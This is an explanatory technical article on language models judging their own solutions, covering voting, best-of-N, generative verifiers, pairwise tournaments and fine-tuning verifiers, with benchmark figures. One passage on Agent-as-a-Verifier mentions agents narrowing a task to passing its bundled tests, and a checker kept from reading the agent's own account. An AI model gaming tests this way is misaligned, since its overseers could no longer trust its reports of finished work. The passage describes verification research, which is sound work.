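# One language model as both solver and checker: prompting, fine-tuning and evaluation

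## Background: solving, judging, and what counts as one model

A large language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. After training on enough mathematics and code, it can write a solution to a problem or, given a different instruction, read a solution and state whether it is correct. One model can therefore write several solutions to a problem, score them, and return the one with the highest score. A model is called a generator when it writes solutions and a verifier when it judges whether a given solution is correct. In self-verification, a model judges its own solutions in a separate call.

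It is not obvious that one model can work well as both solver and checker. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, considered verification generally simpler than generation, which is a reason to think it could. But a model that misreads a problem while solving it may well misread it again while checking. Most of the controlled evidence comes from open models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, released in 2024 and 2025, working on mathematics and code, where a program can usually determine whether an answer is right.

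### Sampling many solutions

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. If x is the problem and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on are the tokens of the solution, the probability of the whole solution is a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

At each step the model computes a raw score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the program turns these scores into probabilities proportional to exp(z/γ), where γ is the temperature. As γ approaches zero, the probability of the top-scoring token approaches 1, and the model writes the same solution every time (greedy decoding). At higher temperatures the program draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. Each draw affects later ones, so two runs on the same problem, called samples, can follow different steps and reach different answers.

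Drawing more samples raises the chance that at least one is correct. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 solutions per problem from Meta's open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 problems from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.4% at 10,000. But a user wants one answer, and when Brown and colleagues chose it by voting or with a trained scoring model, the largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

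Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, splits the chance of success into two factors: the chance that a correct candidate exists, and the chance that the verifier selects it if it does. Suppose the verifier accepts or rejects each solution and the system hands in a random one from those accepted. Let p be the chance that a sample is correct, t the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong solutions that it accepts, known as the false positive rate. For N samples on one problem,

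P(success) = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ), with a = t·p and s = t·p + f·(1 − p).

Here s is the chance that a sample passes the verifier. As N grows, the bracket approaches 1 and success approaches a/s, the share of accepted solutions that are correct. If p = 0.3, t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, ten samples contain a correct solution 97% of the time, but the system succeeds only about 66% of the time, and further samples add almost nothing. Halving the false positive rate would raise this limit to 79%.

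Llama-3-8B-Instruct is right 27% of the time on average on the 128 MATH problems. If all the problems were equally hard, it would reach 96% coverage after ten tries. The actual figure, according to Iyengar, is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

### Picking by vote and picking by score

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, needs no verifier. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced it under the latter name. The program extracts the final answer aᵢ from each sample, ignores the reasoning, and returns the most common answer, which is the a that maximises Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a). The indicator 1(·) equals 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise. In one illustration, a model works through a problem about selling eggs three times. Two runs reach 18 dollars and the other makes a mistake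 and gets a different answer, so the vote returns 18.

The method relies on correct solutions reaching the same answer while wrong ones reach different answers. With 40 samples per problem, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model had assigned to the solution, adjusted for length. This did not improve accuracy (74.1%), because the probabilities were all similar. The generator's own probabilities are therefore a poor substitute for a judgement of the solution, and a verifier has to supply information that they lack.

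Voting fails where one particular error is more common than the right answer. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed 256 samples per problem from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on MATH-500, a subset of 500 MATH problems. A correct answer turned up for 88% of the problems, but the vote levelled off at 45% after about 64 samples. In the limit the vote returns the model's most common answer, right or wrong, so on a problem where that answer is wrong more samples only entrench it. (The word "majority" is loose, incidentally. The model was right more than half the time on just 20% of the problems, and the vote won many of the others because the wrong answers disagreed with one another.)

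In best-of-N, the system samples N solutions, the verifier scores each, and the system returns the one with the highest score instead of taking a vote. A good enough verifier could find the single correct solution in a pool of a hundred, which a vote would nearly always miss. With a weaker verifier, sampling more solutions can eventually make results worse. Cobbe and colleagues found that their 6-billion-parameter system improved up to about 400 solutions per problem and then got worse. They explained that a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. They also combined the two methods and, with 100 samples, got the best results by letting only the three to five top-ranked solutions vote.

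### A score or a written verdict

A verifier must give each solution a numerical score in order to rank them. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on GSM8K for two passes over the data, then sampled 100 solutions to each training problem. They labelled each solution by its final answer alone, so a solution that reached the right answer through bad reasoning counted as correct. They then trained a second network, the verifier, to predict the label. Its score came from an added layer with two parameters, a gain and a bias, applied to the raw score of one reserved token. At test time the system sampled 100 solutions and returned the one with the highest score.

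With this method, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Verification also remained effective when the verifier was much smaller than the generator. Cobbe and colleagues concluded from this that the verifier may often rely on coarse cues rather than a thorough check.

A scoring layer gives no grounds for its number. A generative verifier gives its judgement as text. In the version that Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, proposed, the input consists of the problem, the solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and the score is the probability of Yes as the next token:

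score = p(Yes | problem, solution, question).

This needs no extra layer, and it lets the model reason before it answers, in what is called a verification rationale. Because the model predicts Yes or No from text that includes the rationale, an error that the rationale exposes can change the verdict. One can also sample several rationales for the same solution and average the resulting scores. Zhang and colleagues normally sampled 32.

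In one of their examples, Tim cancels a cable package that costs 60 dollars a month. He replaces it with Netflix for 10 dollars and a bundle of Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost 10 dollars each, at 20% off. The task is to find how much he saves. The candidate solution prices the bundle at 80% of 10 dollars, or 8 dollars, adds 10 for Netflix, and subtracts 18 from 60 to get 42. This is wrong because 10 dollars is the price of each service, not of both together. The bundle costs 80% of 20 dollars, which is 16, so Tim pays 26 and saves 34. The verifier with a scoring layer gave the wrong solution a score of 0.999. The generative verifier went through the steps, marked the price of the bundle as incorrect, recomputed the saving as 34 dollars, and gave the solution a score of 0.0015.

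Zhang and colleagues chose this example to illustrate their method, and a written rationale does not guarantee sound reasoning. In another of their examples, about the time Carol spends on a song, the generative verifier correctly rejects the solution, but its rationale marks a correct sum (4 + 2 + 1.5 = 7.5 hours) as incorrect. The subscription example is also not self-verification, because Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the solutions to the grade-school problems and smaller Gemma models, which Zhang and colleagues had trained to judge, scored them.

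### What "the same model" can mean

Cobbe and colleagues kept the generator and verifier as separate networks so that they could limit the generator's training and prevent overfitting. They started the verifier from the generator's weights, which worked slightly better than starting from the original GPT-3, and noted that it should in principle be possible to combine the two networks. At about the same time, Shen, Yin and colleagues (2021) combined them in *Generate & Rank*, using BART, an earlier type of language model. They trained one shared network on the sum of a solving loss and a ranking loss, and added a classifier to produce the ranking score. On Math23K, a set of Chinese word problems, this beat training the generator and ranker separately by 2.2 percentage points. Sharing a network therefore doesn't have to cause overfitting, at least in a small model that writes short arithmetic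 expressions.

Zhang and colleagues turned judging into text prediction, which also removed the need for the classifier and let solving and judging use the same output layer and training loss. The following year, *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) assumed one language model for both roles, either prompted to judge or fine-tuned to judge on a specific task. This assumption helped the paper compare the computation used for solving and judging, since a generator and verifier of equal size use the same computation per token. However, it also described prompting and fine-tuning as one model, though they are quite different arrangements. Training a model jointly on solving and judging is a third.

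In the strictest arrangement, the solver and checker have identical weights and only the prompt changes. Singhi and colleagues ran Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct this way and called it GenRM-Base. A plainer name is "prompted verifier", because the unchanged generator is prompted to judge. It requires no additional training.

A fine-tuned verifier is a copy of the generator with further training on examples of judging. Singhi and colleagues made such copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which they called GenRM-FT, and kept the originals for solving. The copy is the same size as the generator but has different weights, so the operator has to store both. An adapter takes less storage because it is a small set of extra weights, which the operator loads on top of the shared model for judging and removes for solving. Even so, "the same model" is a loose description of a fine-tuned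 copy, especially for GenRM-FT, because the stronger GPT-4o wrote the verification rationales for its training and so contributed part of the verifier's skill.

A jointly trained model is a single set of weights trained both to solve problems and to judge solutions. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes a recent example. Each of its judging examples consists of a problem, a solution the model generated, and a label for whether that solution is correct, and the model is rewarded when its verdict matches the label. The verifiers of Zhang and colleagues are also jointly trained, since their data mixed correct solutions with verdicts, but they scored Gemini's solutions on GSM8K, so a jointly trained model does not necessarily judge its own solutions.

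The arrangement affects how one should read a result. If a prompted verifier picks better answers than a vote does, the generator's weights already held a usable ability to judge. If a fine-tuned copy does so, the improvement may come from the new training data. *Putting the Value Back in RL* (2025) distinguishes its jointly trained reasoner and verifier from a reasoning model that is only prompted to judge. Using different weights also seems to protect only partly against shared mistakes. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 fooled at least six of eight language-model judges.

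### Checking inside one chain, and rewriting the answer

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B write long chains of thought before they answer, in which they often recheck earlier steps. Many authors call this self-verification too. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) uses the term for these rechecks and finds that most of them confirm what the model has already written. *First Try Matters* (2025) similarly found that reflections in long chains used a fair number of tokens but improved accuracy only marginally. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) applies the term differently, to pipelines that train a model to evaluate either its own outputs or those of a fixed generator.

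The findings about rechecks do not carry over directly to a separate call. A recheck inside a chain continues the text it is checking, and the user gets one final answer with no score. Singhi and colleagues point out that the user also cannot control how much computation the model spends on the recheck. A separate call starts from the problem and a finished solution, and returns a score to compare across N candidates. The operator decides how many of these calls to make. A reasoning model may do both, rechecking itself while solving and then judging the finished solution in a new call.

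Self-correction changes the answer, whereas self-verification only judges candidate answers and leaves them unchanged. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) describes three stages of self-correction: the model writes an initial response, produces feedback on it, and uses the feedback to refine it. Accuracy after the last stage is a poor measure of how well the model verifies, because it may find an error but fail to fix it, or may change a solution that was already correct.

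Still, results on self-correction bear on judging. That 2024 survey identified feedback as the bottleneck, and found no earlier work in which feedback from a prompted model led to successful self-correction on general tasks. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) studied revision without outside supervision and found larger average gains across models on sub-tasks that two language-model judges, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, had rated as easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65). Gains were negligible or negative on sub-tasks such as movie recommendation, which scored low on both verifiability and the amount of reasoning required.

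## Switching to the judging role by prompt

With a prompted verifier, the same network solves and judges, and only the input changes. As a solver the model computes p(solution | problem), and as a judge it computes p(Yes | problem, solution, instruction). A high value for the first does not guarantee a high value for the second. The model can assign high probability to each token of a solution while writing it, yet assign more probability to No than to Yes when given the finished solution to judge.

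The judge also has more information than the solver had. When a model writes the third line of a solution, it cannot check that line against the seventh, which does not exist yet. The judge has the whole solution in its input before it writes anything, so it can use evidence such as a contradiction between two lines or an answer of an absurd size. Whether a model does so has to be tested, and the result depends a good deal on how the operator sets up the judging call.

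### What the judge reads

The judging call can continue the conversation in which the model solved the problem, or it can start a new one. If it continues, the input includes the whole conversation so far, and the format marks the solution as the model's own. If it starts a new one, the operator pastes in the problem and a solution without saying who wrote the solution. Best-of-N systems generally use new conversations, partly because the operator can then run all the judging calls in parallel.

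A fresh context also lets the operator control what the judge knows. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks the work of AI agents through several separate model calls. One call lists what the task requires without seeing the agent's account of its own work. That account might lead it to adopt a goal that the agent had narrowed, for example to passing the tests that came with the task.

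The operator must also decide whether to show the judge only the final answer or the full reasoning. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared the two on versions of Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter open model from Alibaba. One version had only supervised fine-tuning, on 14 million examples. The others then went through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, in one field or in five at once. They were rewarded only for performing the tasks, so they relied on the prompt alone to act as judges. Each version judged its own outputs on four benchmarks: AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), LiveCodeBench v5 (programming), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and IFEval (instructions about format and length). Each cell below gives the judge score with the answer only, then the score with the full reasoning.

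| Version of the model | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench v5 | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 72.9 / 91.8 | 84.4 / 95.7 | 48.3 / 73.4 | 81.6 / 72.3 |
| Then reinforcement learning on mathematics | 81.2 / 93.8 | 87.2 / 93.7 | 60.9 / 56.2 | 77.8 / 64.2 |
| Then reinforcement learning on agent tasks | 76.7 / 95.3 | 91.6 / 99.4 | 55.1 / 81.1 | 85.1 / 88.5 |
| Then reinforcement learning on all five fields | 86.7 / 86.2 | 72.3 / 76.1 | 55.9 / 42.6 | 80.5 / 27.5 |

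In mathematics and programming, showing the judge the full reasoning nearly always helped, as expected, since a judge given only a bare answer such as 204 can do little except solve the problem again. On IFEval, every version except the one trained on agent tasks judged better without the reasoning. *To Mix or To Merge* attributes this reversal to a gap between intention and execution. When the reasoning includes a plan to write exactly three bullet points, for example, the judge credits the plan without checking the output.

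That explanation cannot account for the worst score in the table. The version trained on all five fields followed the instructions on 93.5% of IFEval prompts. If the judge score is the share of correct verdicts, wrongly accepted outputs can explain at most 6.5 of the 72.5 points it lost. The rest must come from the opposite error, in which the model rejects its own correct outputs.

The model's accuracy as a solver also affects how to interpret the other columns. The version trained on mathematics solved 77.7% of AIME 2024, so a judge that always answered Yes would score 77.7, only 3.5 points below the answer-only score of 81.2. The version with supervised fine-tuning alone solved 56.0%, so always answering Yes would score only 56.0, which makes its 91.8 with full reasoning much more impressive.

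Training a model to solve did not reliably make it a better judge. Across the trained versions, solving ability correlated positively with answer-only judging (0.63) and negatively with full-reasoning judging (−0.53). These correlations are imprecise because there are so few models, but the drop in the bottom row is too large to dismiss. An operator who relies on a prompted verifier should therefore test its judging again after each round of training on solving.

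### One verdict or the average of several

The judge that uses the fewest tokens answers Yes or No immediately, so the model cannot redo a calculation first. Writing a verification rationale before the verdict lets the model redo the calculation, but it adds hundreds or thousands of tokens, and the score then depends on which rationale the model happened to write.

Averaging over K rationales, as Zhang and colleagues did, reduces this dependence. If vᵢ is the i-th rationale,

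score = (1/K) × Σᵢ p(Yes | problem, solution, vᵢ, instruction), for i from 1 to K.

Suppose that K is 4 and that two solutions compete. Solution A gets Yes-probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.10 and 0.97, because one of its four rationales finds an error. Solution B gets 0.90, 0.92, 0.88 and 0.94. With only the first rationale for each, A wins by 0.98 to 0.90. The averages are 0.75 for A and 0.91 for B, so B wins. (B need not be correct, of course. The single objection to A could be mistaken.)

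Some commercial services do not provide token probabilities. The operator can then use the fraction of the K rationales that end in Yes as a coarser estimate of the same quantity. With four rationales, the only possible scores are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so ties are common.

If the rationales are independent, averaging the scores from K of them reduces the variance in proportion to 1/K, but it does not reduce any error they share. A model that misses the word "each" in a problem about two subscriptions may miss it in all 32 rationales, and the average will then be a confident wrong score. Testing whether models are especially lenient towards their own errors requires separate controls.

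### Early failures and a large search

The first careful studies of prompted self-checking were discouraging. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's models answer a question, review the answer for problems in the same conversation, and then revise it. GPT-4's accuracy on the grade-school problems of GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. Some earlier work had found gains, but it used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. Without that help, the models changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

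*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) found much the same with GPT-4. It used puzzles whose solutions a program can check exactly, such as colouring a graph so that no two neighbours share a colour. When GPT-4 criticised its own answers and tried again, performance fell sharply on some of the tasks. When a correct external checker provided the criticism instead, performance rose substantially, and most of the improvement remained even when the only feedback was to try again. The benefit therefore came mostly from accurate decisions to accept or reject answers.

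Both experiments are dated, since GPT-4 is several generations old. A wrong verdict also does more harm in them than in best-of-N. In a loop of criticism and revision, the model discards a correct answer after a false rejection and may never find it again. In best-of-N, a false rejection only lowers the solution's score, and the solution can still be chosen if the others score lower or if other verdicts on it are favourable.

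Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) tested this second arrangement in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 solutions per problem and judged each one 50 times, for 10,000 verdicts per problem. They prompted the model to rewrite each solution as a theorem with lemmas and a proof before looking for errors. The system averaged the 50 verdicts for each solution and kept every solution whose average was within 0.05 of the best. If several remained, the model compared each pair 100 times, and the system returned the solution that won the most match-ups.

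On 15 problems from AIME 2024, a single attempt solved one, a majority vote over the 200 solutions solved four, and self-verification solved eight. In the same order, the methods solved 63, 75 and 97 of 140 problems on the reasoning part of LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark, 104, 118 and 135 of 200 on its mathematics part, and 426, 460 and 467 of 500 on MATH. Each figure comes from one run. Four extra AIME problems could be luck, but 22 extra reasoning problems are hard to explain by luck. The comparison with voting is fair in that both methods chose from the same kind of pool, but less fair on compute, because voting needed no verdicts.

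The improvement was smallest on MATH, where the vote was already right 92% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues also found that verification improved as the pool of solutions grew, which they called implicit scaling. A larger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution that is also clearly written, which makes it easier to recognise. Cobbe and colleagues saw the reverse with their trained scorer in 2021, when results worsened as pools grew beyond about 400 solutions. Zhao and colleagues made two other observations that are relevant to writing a judging prompt. Long exploratory reasoning helps a model find an answer but is harder to check than an orderly proof. Comparing two solutions also helps the model locate errors, because the place where they diverge is a good place to look.

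### Why separate scores saturate

Pointwise judging scores each solution in its own call. Its weakness is that the judge has no fixed standard for what a given score means. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a programming problem from LiveCodeBench v6. The task was to assign elements to groups by divisibility, choosing the element with the smallest index when several fit a group. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote 16 programs, of which four were correct. When it then rated each program from 1 to 10, it gave 12 of them a 10.

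At least eight wrong programs therefore shared the top score. A random choice among the 12 would have been right at most a third of the time, and the system selected a wrong one. That program compared every group with every element, which worked on the small examples in the problem statement but exceeded the time limit on large inputs. It looks fine on its own because its logic is correct and its only fault is that a much faster method exists. When the model compared programs in pairs, it could see the faster method, and a program that enumerated the divisors of each group's size ranked first.

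In a second, harder case from the same benchmark, only one of 16 programs was correct. Pointwise judging scored it 8 out of 10 and a wrong program 10, so the correct program would have lost even without ties. In pairwise judging, the correct program won every weighted comparison.

Singh and colleagues chose these cases because the two methods disagreed, so the cases illustrate a mechanism but do not measure how often it operates. Saturation may occur because the model cannot tell the solutions apart when it sees each one alone, or because it has a slight preference that disappears when it has to write a whole number. Comparing the solutions addresses the first problem, and a finer scale or an average over several verdicts addresses the second.

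### A tournament of paired ratings

Comparing every pair is expensive. Sixteen solutions make 120 pairs, and the number grows roughly with the square of the pool. *V1* proposes a method called V1-Infer that chooses a small number of useful comparisons. (A companion method, V1-PairRL, trains a model to make them.)

In each comparison, the model that wrote the solutions reads two of them and rates both from 1 to 10. If the ratings are rᵢ and rⱼ, the comparison gets the weight

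wᵢⱼ = max(|rᵢ − rⱼ| / 9, τ),

where τ is a small positive number that keeps a tie from counting for nothing. A solution's outcome v is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Its overall score is the weighted share of comparisons that it has won:

μᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vᵢⱼ / Σⱼ wᵢⱼ,

with the sums running over the opponents it has met. Suppose a solution beats one opponent by 9 to 3 and loses to another by 5 to 6. The win has a weight of 6/9 and the loss a weight of 1/9, so μ is 0.667 / 0.778, or about 0.86. An ordinary count of wins would give 0.5. The weighting treats a wide gap between the ratings as a sign of confidence, which is reasonable but can go wrong, because a model may be confidently mistaken.

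The comparisons come in two phases. In the coverage phase, the program first pairs the solutions at random, so that each is compared at least once. It then pairs each solution that has had fewer comparisons than a set minimum with one whose current score is similar. Without this phase, a correct solution that had one unlucky pairing might never be compared again.

The second phase works like a Swiss-system chess tournament, where players with similar records meet in each round. The program sorts the solutions by μ and pairs neighbours in the ranking, preferring pairs that have not met and whose scores are nearly equal. Matches between close rivals are useful because they can change the order, while a match between the best and worst solutions would add almost no information. After each round, the program updates the scores and sorts again, until it has used all the comparisons allowed. For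 16 solutions, Singh and colleagues allowed 16, 32 or 48 comparisons.

On CodeContests, a set of 165 competitive programming problems, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B reached 66.1% with pointwise judging of its own solutions and 73.3% with pairwise judging. Qwen3-4B-Instruct went from 39.4% to 46.1%. On HMMT 2025, a set from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, the two models gained 10.0 and 6.7 percentage points. The set has only 30 problems, so those gains amount to three problems and two problems.

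The pointwise baseline used the same scale from 1 to 10, so the scale doesn't explain the difference between the methods. However, pairwise judging could make up to three times as many judging calls on the same 16 solutions, so Singh and colleagues also compared the methods at an equal total of 64 model calls for solving and judging combined. In that comparison, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 33% on the programming benchmarks with pointwise judging and 45% with pairwise judging.

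This evidence is stronger but still incomplete. The pointwise method used its 64 calls to generate 32 solutions and rate each one once. Generating 16 solutions and averaging three ratings for each might have been a fairer comparison, because averaging would have broken many of the ties. Counting calls also slightly favors the pairwise method, since a judge processes more text when it reads two solutions than when it reads one.

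The gains were largest on difficult problems. On LiveCodeBench v6, GPT-OSS-20B solved 99.3% of the easy problems in a single attempt, so it had almost no room to improve. On the hard ones, it rose from 40.2% to 63.9% with 48 comparisons per problem. The careful choice of pairs contributed less than the comparisons themselves. With the same budget, the model reached 72.5% on the whole benchmark using random pairs and 76.3% using V1-Infer, a difference of five problems out of 131. A simpler system could use random pairs and keep most of the benefit.

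Mathematics and programming contests have short, self-contained solutions. To test longer work, Singh and colleagues used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real problem reports from Python projects. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight candidate patches for each report and then chose among them. As a judge, it was given only the report and the proposed changes. It could not run the code and had no access to the rest of the project. Pairwise judging resolved 33.3% of the reports, pointwise judging 28.3%, and taking the first patch without verification 26.3%. Compared with no verification, pointwise self-verification resolved about six more reports and pairwise self-verification about 21 more.

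Instead of choosing one solution from the pool, a model can also combine several into a new one and repeat this over many rounds, which is called recursive self-aggregation. Singh and colleagues found that each round reduced the share of problems with at least one correct solution in the pool, because merging discarded correct solutions that were in the minority. On LiveCodeBench v6, V1-Infer with 48 judging calls outperformed aggregation's best result.

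Judging and aggregation can be combined. On AIME 2025, Singh and colleagues had the model judge its 16 candidates after every two rounds of aggregation and build the next round from the best eight. With pairwise judging, accuracy reached 90% early and settled at 93.3%, in less time than aggregation alone needed for similar accuracy. With pointwise judging, accuracy improved more slowly than with no judging.

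### Scores from the whole distribution

A comparison can still end in a tie if the judge has to give whole-number scores. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* that a judge with an ordinary integer scale gave equal scores in about 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an AI agent performs by typing commands into a computer. To address this, they use the probabilities the model assigns to all the possible scores instead of keeping only the most probable score, as an ordinary judge does.

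Consider a scale from 1 to 5. The model assigns a 60% probability to 5 and 40% to 4 for one attempt, and 90% to 5 and 10% to 4 for another. Both attempts receive a 5 if the model writes its most probable score. The expected scores are 4.6 and 4.9, which puts the second attempt ahead. The full formula also averages over C criteria and K repeated judgements:

R = (1/CK) × Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(v_g | task, criterion c, attempt) × φ(v_g).

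Here v_g is one of G possible grades and φ(v_g) is its numerical value. Kwok and colleagues used 20 grades, written as letters so that each is a single token. For programming tasks they used three criteria: whether the attempt meets the requirements, whether the output has the right form, and whether the logs are free of signs of failure.

The expected score produced no exact ties. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, it ranked a successful attempt above a failed one in 74.7% of pairs with one judgement and in 77.5% with 16. An ordinary judge needed 16 judgements to match the expected score with one, and averaging them reduced its ties to 5.5%. Judging by three criteria together reached 78.3%, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for each criterion alone. A good part of saturation therefore seems to come from rounding to a written number, which hides the model's preference between attempts.

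One of their cases also shows the drawback of always picking a winner. The task was to write a faster version of a slow database query. Both agents produced a faster query, but only one waited five minutes for the original to finish and compared the results directly. Over 100 repetitions, an ordinary judge on a five-point scale tied the two attempts 88 times, preferred the right one 12 times, and never preferred the wrong one. When the expected score on the same scale was used instead, the judge preferred the right attempt 69 times and the wrong one 31 times. With 20 grades, the split was 77 to 23. If the ordinary judge had broken its ties with a coin toss, it would have been right about 56 times, so the finer scores did contain information. But many of the ties reflected real uncertainty, and the finer scores turned some of them into errors.

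To select from a pool, the system converts each pair of scores into a probability that one attempt is better. It first rescales R to lie between 0 and 1 and then computes

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ))).

The tournament first places the N attempts in a random circle and compares neighbours. Each attempt appears once in the first position of the prompt and once in the second, so a general preference for either position cancels out on average. The k attempts with the best results become pivots. The tournament then compares every other attempt with each pivot, and the pivots with one another. The attempt with the highest average P wins. This takes N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2 comparisons in total. With 20 attempts and two pivots, that is 57 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 190. With five attempts there are only ten pairs, so the tournament saves little or nothing.

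V1-Infer uses its later comparisons on closely ranked solutions anywhere in the ranking, while the pivot tournament concentrates on the leaders. The pivot tournament makes more sense if the aim is to return a single solution, because the order of the losers does not matter. Kwok and colleagues reported that it outperformed V1-Infer with fewer comparisons, on pools of 20 attempts per task.

In most of these results, one model judged another's attempts, so they don't measure self-verification. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) reported on the project's page in April that success on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 81.8% to 86.4% when Gemini 2.5 Flash judged attempts by Claude Opus 4.6. In the July 2026 paper, success rose from 83.1% to 86.5% when Gemini judged attempts by GPT-5.5. A perfect choice among the five attempts would have given 92.1%.

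In the project's August 2026 release, DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model from China, made five attempts at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and then judged its own attempts using its token probabilities. The success rate rose from 79% for a single attempt to the 88.0% (plus or minus 0.6 points) that Sun and colleagues report, or about 78 tasks.

All five attempts succeeded on 50 tasks and all five failed on three, so the choice between attempts mattered on only the other 36. Choosing at random would give a success rate of 79%, or about 70 tasks, which is the 50 certain ones plus about 20 of the 36. DeepSeek, with no training as a judge, chose a successful attempt on about 28 of the 36, so it made about half of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge could have made.

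The starting figure is less certain than the final one. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model's July 31 version solved 82.7% of the same benchmark. From that baseline, the gain would be about five points instead of nine. Scores also depend on the software that connects the model to the terminal, so both baselines may be right for their own settings.

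Sun and colleagues ran the same selection method on the same attempts with another model, gpt-5.6-luna, as the judge, and used its written scores instead of token probabilities. With this setup, the method solved 74 tasks, including 24 of the 36 that mattered. Since both the judge and the way of scoring changed, it is unclear whether DeepSeek did better because of the probabilities, because it was a better judge, or because it was judging its own work.

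The written scores were also tightly clustered. Of the 180 attempts at the 36 tasks, 139 scored between 0.45 and 0.55, and on 14 tasks the best two attempts were less than 0.02 apart. The formula may cause some of this clustering. Because R lies between 0 and 1, the largest possible difference between two attempts gives a P of only 0.73, so average tournament scores must fall between 0.27 and 0.73. A small margin is therefore a weaker sign of doubt than it would be if scores could range from 0 to 1.

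A judge that only reads can also miss facts that are absent from the text. For example, the record of an agent's commands may not show the final state of the files. In the method that Sun and colleagues propose, gpt-5.6-luna runs tests and inspects files in a reconstructed copy of the agent's workspace. This method solved 80 of the 89 tasks, including 30 of the 36, while the same model solved 24 of the 36 by reading alone. The comparison somewhat favors their method, because it can leave several attempts tied for first place, and they counted a task as solved if any tied attempt was correct.

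## Fine-tuning a copy of the model to judge, and what it adds to prompting

A prompted verifier can use only the judging ability already in the generator's weights. Fine-tuning tries to improve that ability by training a copy of the model on many solutions labelled with good verdicts. The operator has to obtain those examples, pay for the training and store extra weights, so fine-tuning is worthwhile only if the copy judges clearly better than the original with a good prompt.

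### The recipe

Singhi and colleagues followed a recipe Zhang and colleagues had introduced a year earlier. They had the generator, for example Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write four solutions to each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH. The wrong solutions among these 30,000 contain the kinds of mistake this generator makes.

A second model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, then served as the teacher and wrote the verification rationales. Its prompt contained the problem, the sampled solution and the correct solution from the dataset. It wrote four rationales per solution, each ending in Yes or No. In one example, a sign painter charges a dollar per digit to number 40 houses. The sampled solution lists the house numbers correctly but miscounts their digits and gets 61 dollars. GPT-4o recounts the digits, finds 43 on the south side and 41 on the north, and rejects the solution because the total should be 84.

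Next, a program compared the final answer of each solution with the true answer and threw out every rationale whose verdict disagreed. Singhi and colleagues then balanced the rest so that half ended in Yes and half in No. Without this step, a generator that solves 80% of its training problems would produce data in which Yes is right 80% of the time, and the copy could learn to favour Yes whatever the solution contained. (Balancing has a side effect. The scores assume even odds, so they tend to be too low for a generator that is usually right. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so it hardly suffers.)

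Finally, the copy learned to predict the rationale and the verdict from the problem and the solution. Training lowers the loss

L = −Σₜ log p(vₜ | problem, solution, v₁, …, vₜ₋₁),

where v₁, v₂ and so on are the tokens of the rationale, with the verdict at the end. In a rationale of a thousand tokens the verdict is one term in a thousand, so nearly all of the training concerns how to carry out a check.

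### Why only the teacher sees the reference

Keeping only rationales with the correct verdict is a weak filter on its own, because a guess between Yes and No is right half the time. Suppose the teacher finds the error in 40% of wrong solutions and guesses on the others. Of 100 rationales for wrong solutions, 40 are sound and another 30 pass the filter by luck, so 43% of the 70 rationales kept contain no real check. If a reference solution lets the teacher find 90% of the errors, only 5 of the 95 rationales kept passed by luck.

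Zhang and colleagues reported that rationales written without a reference solution were often still poor after filtering, and that supplying one significantly improved the trained verifier. On GSM8K they used any model-written solution that reached the right answer as the reference, so it does not have to be written by a human.

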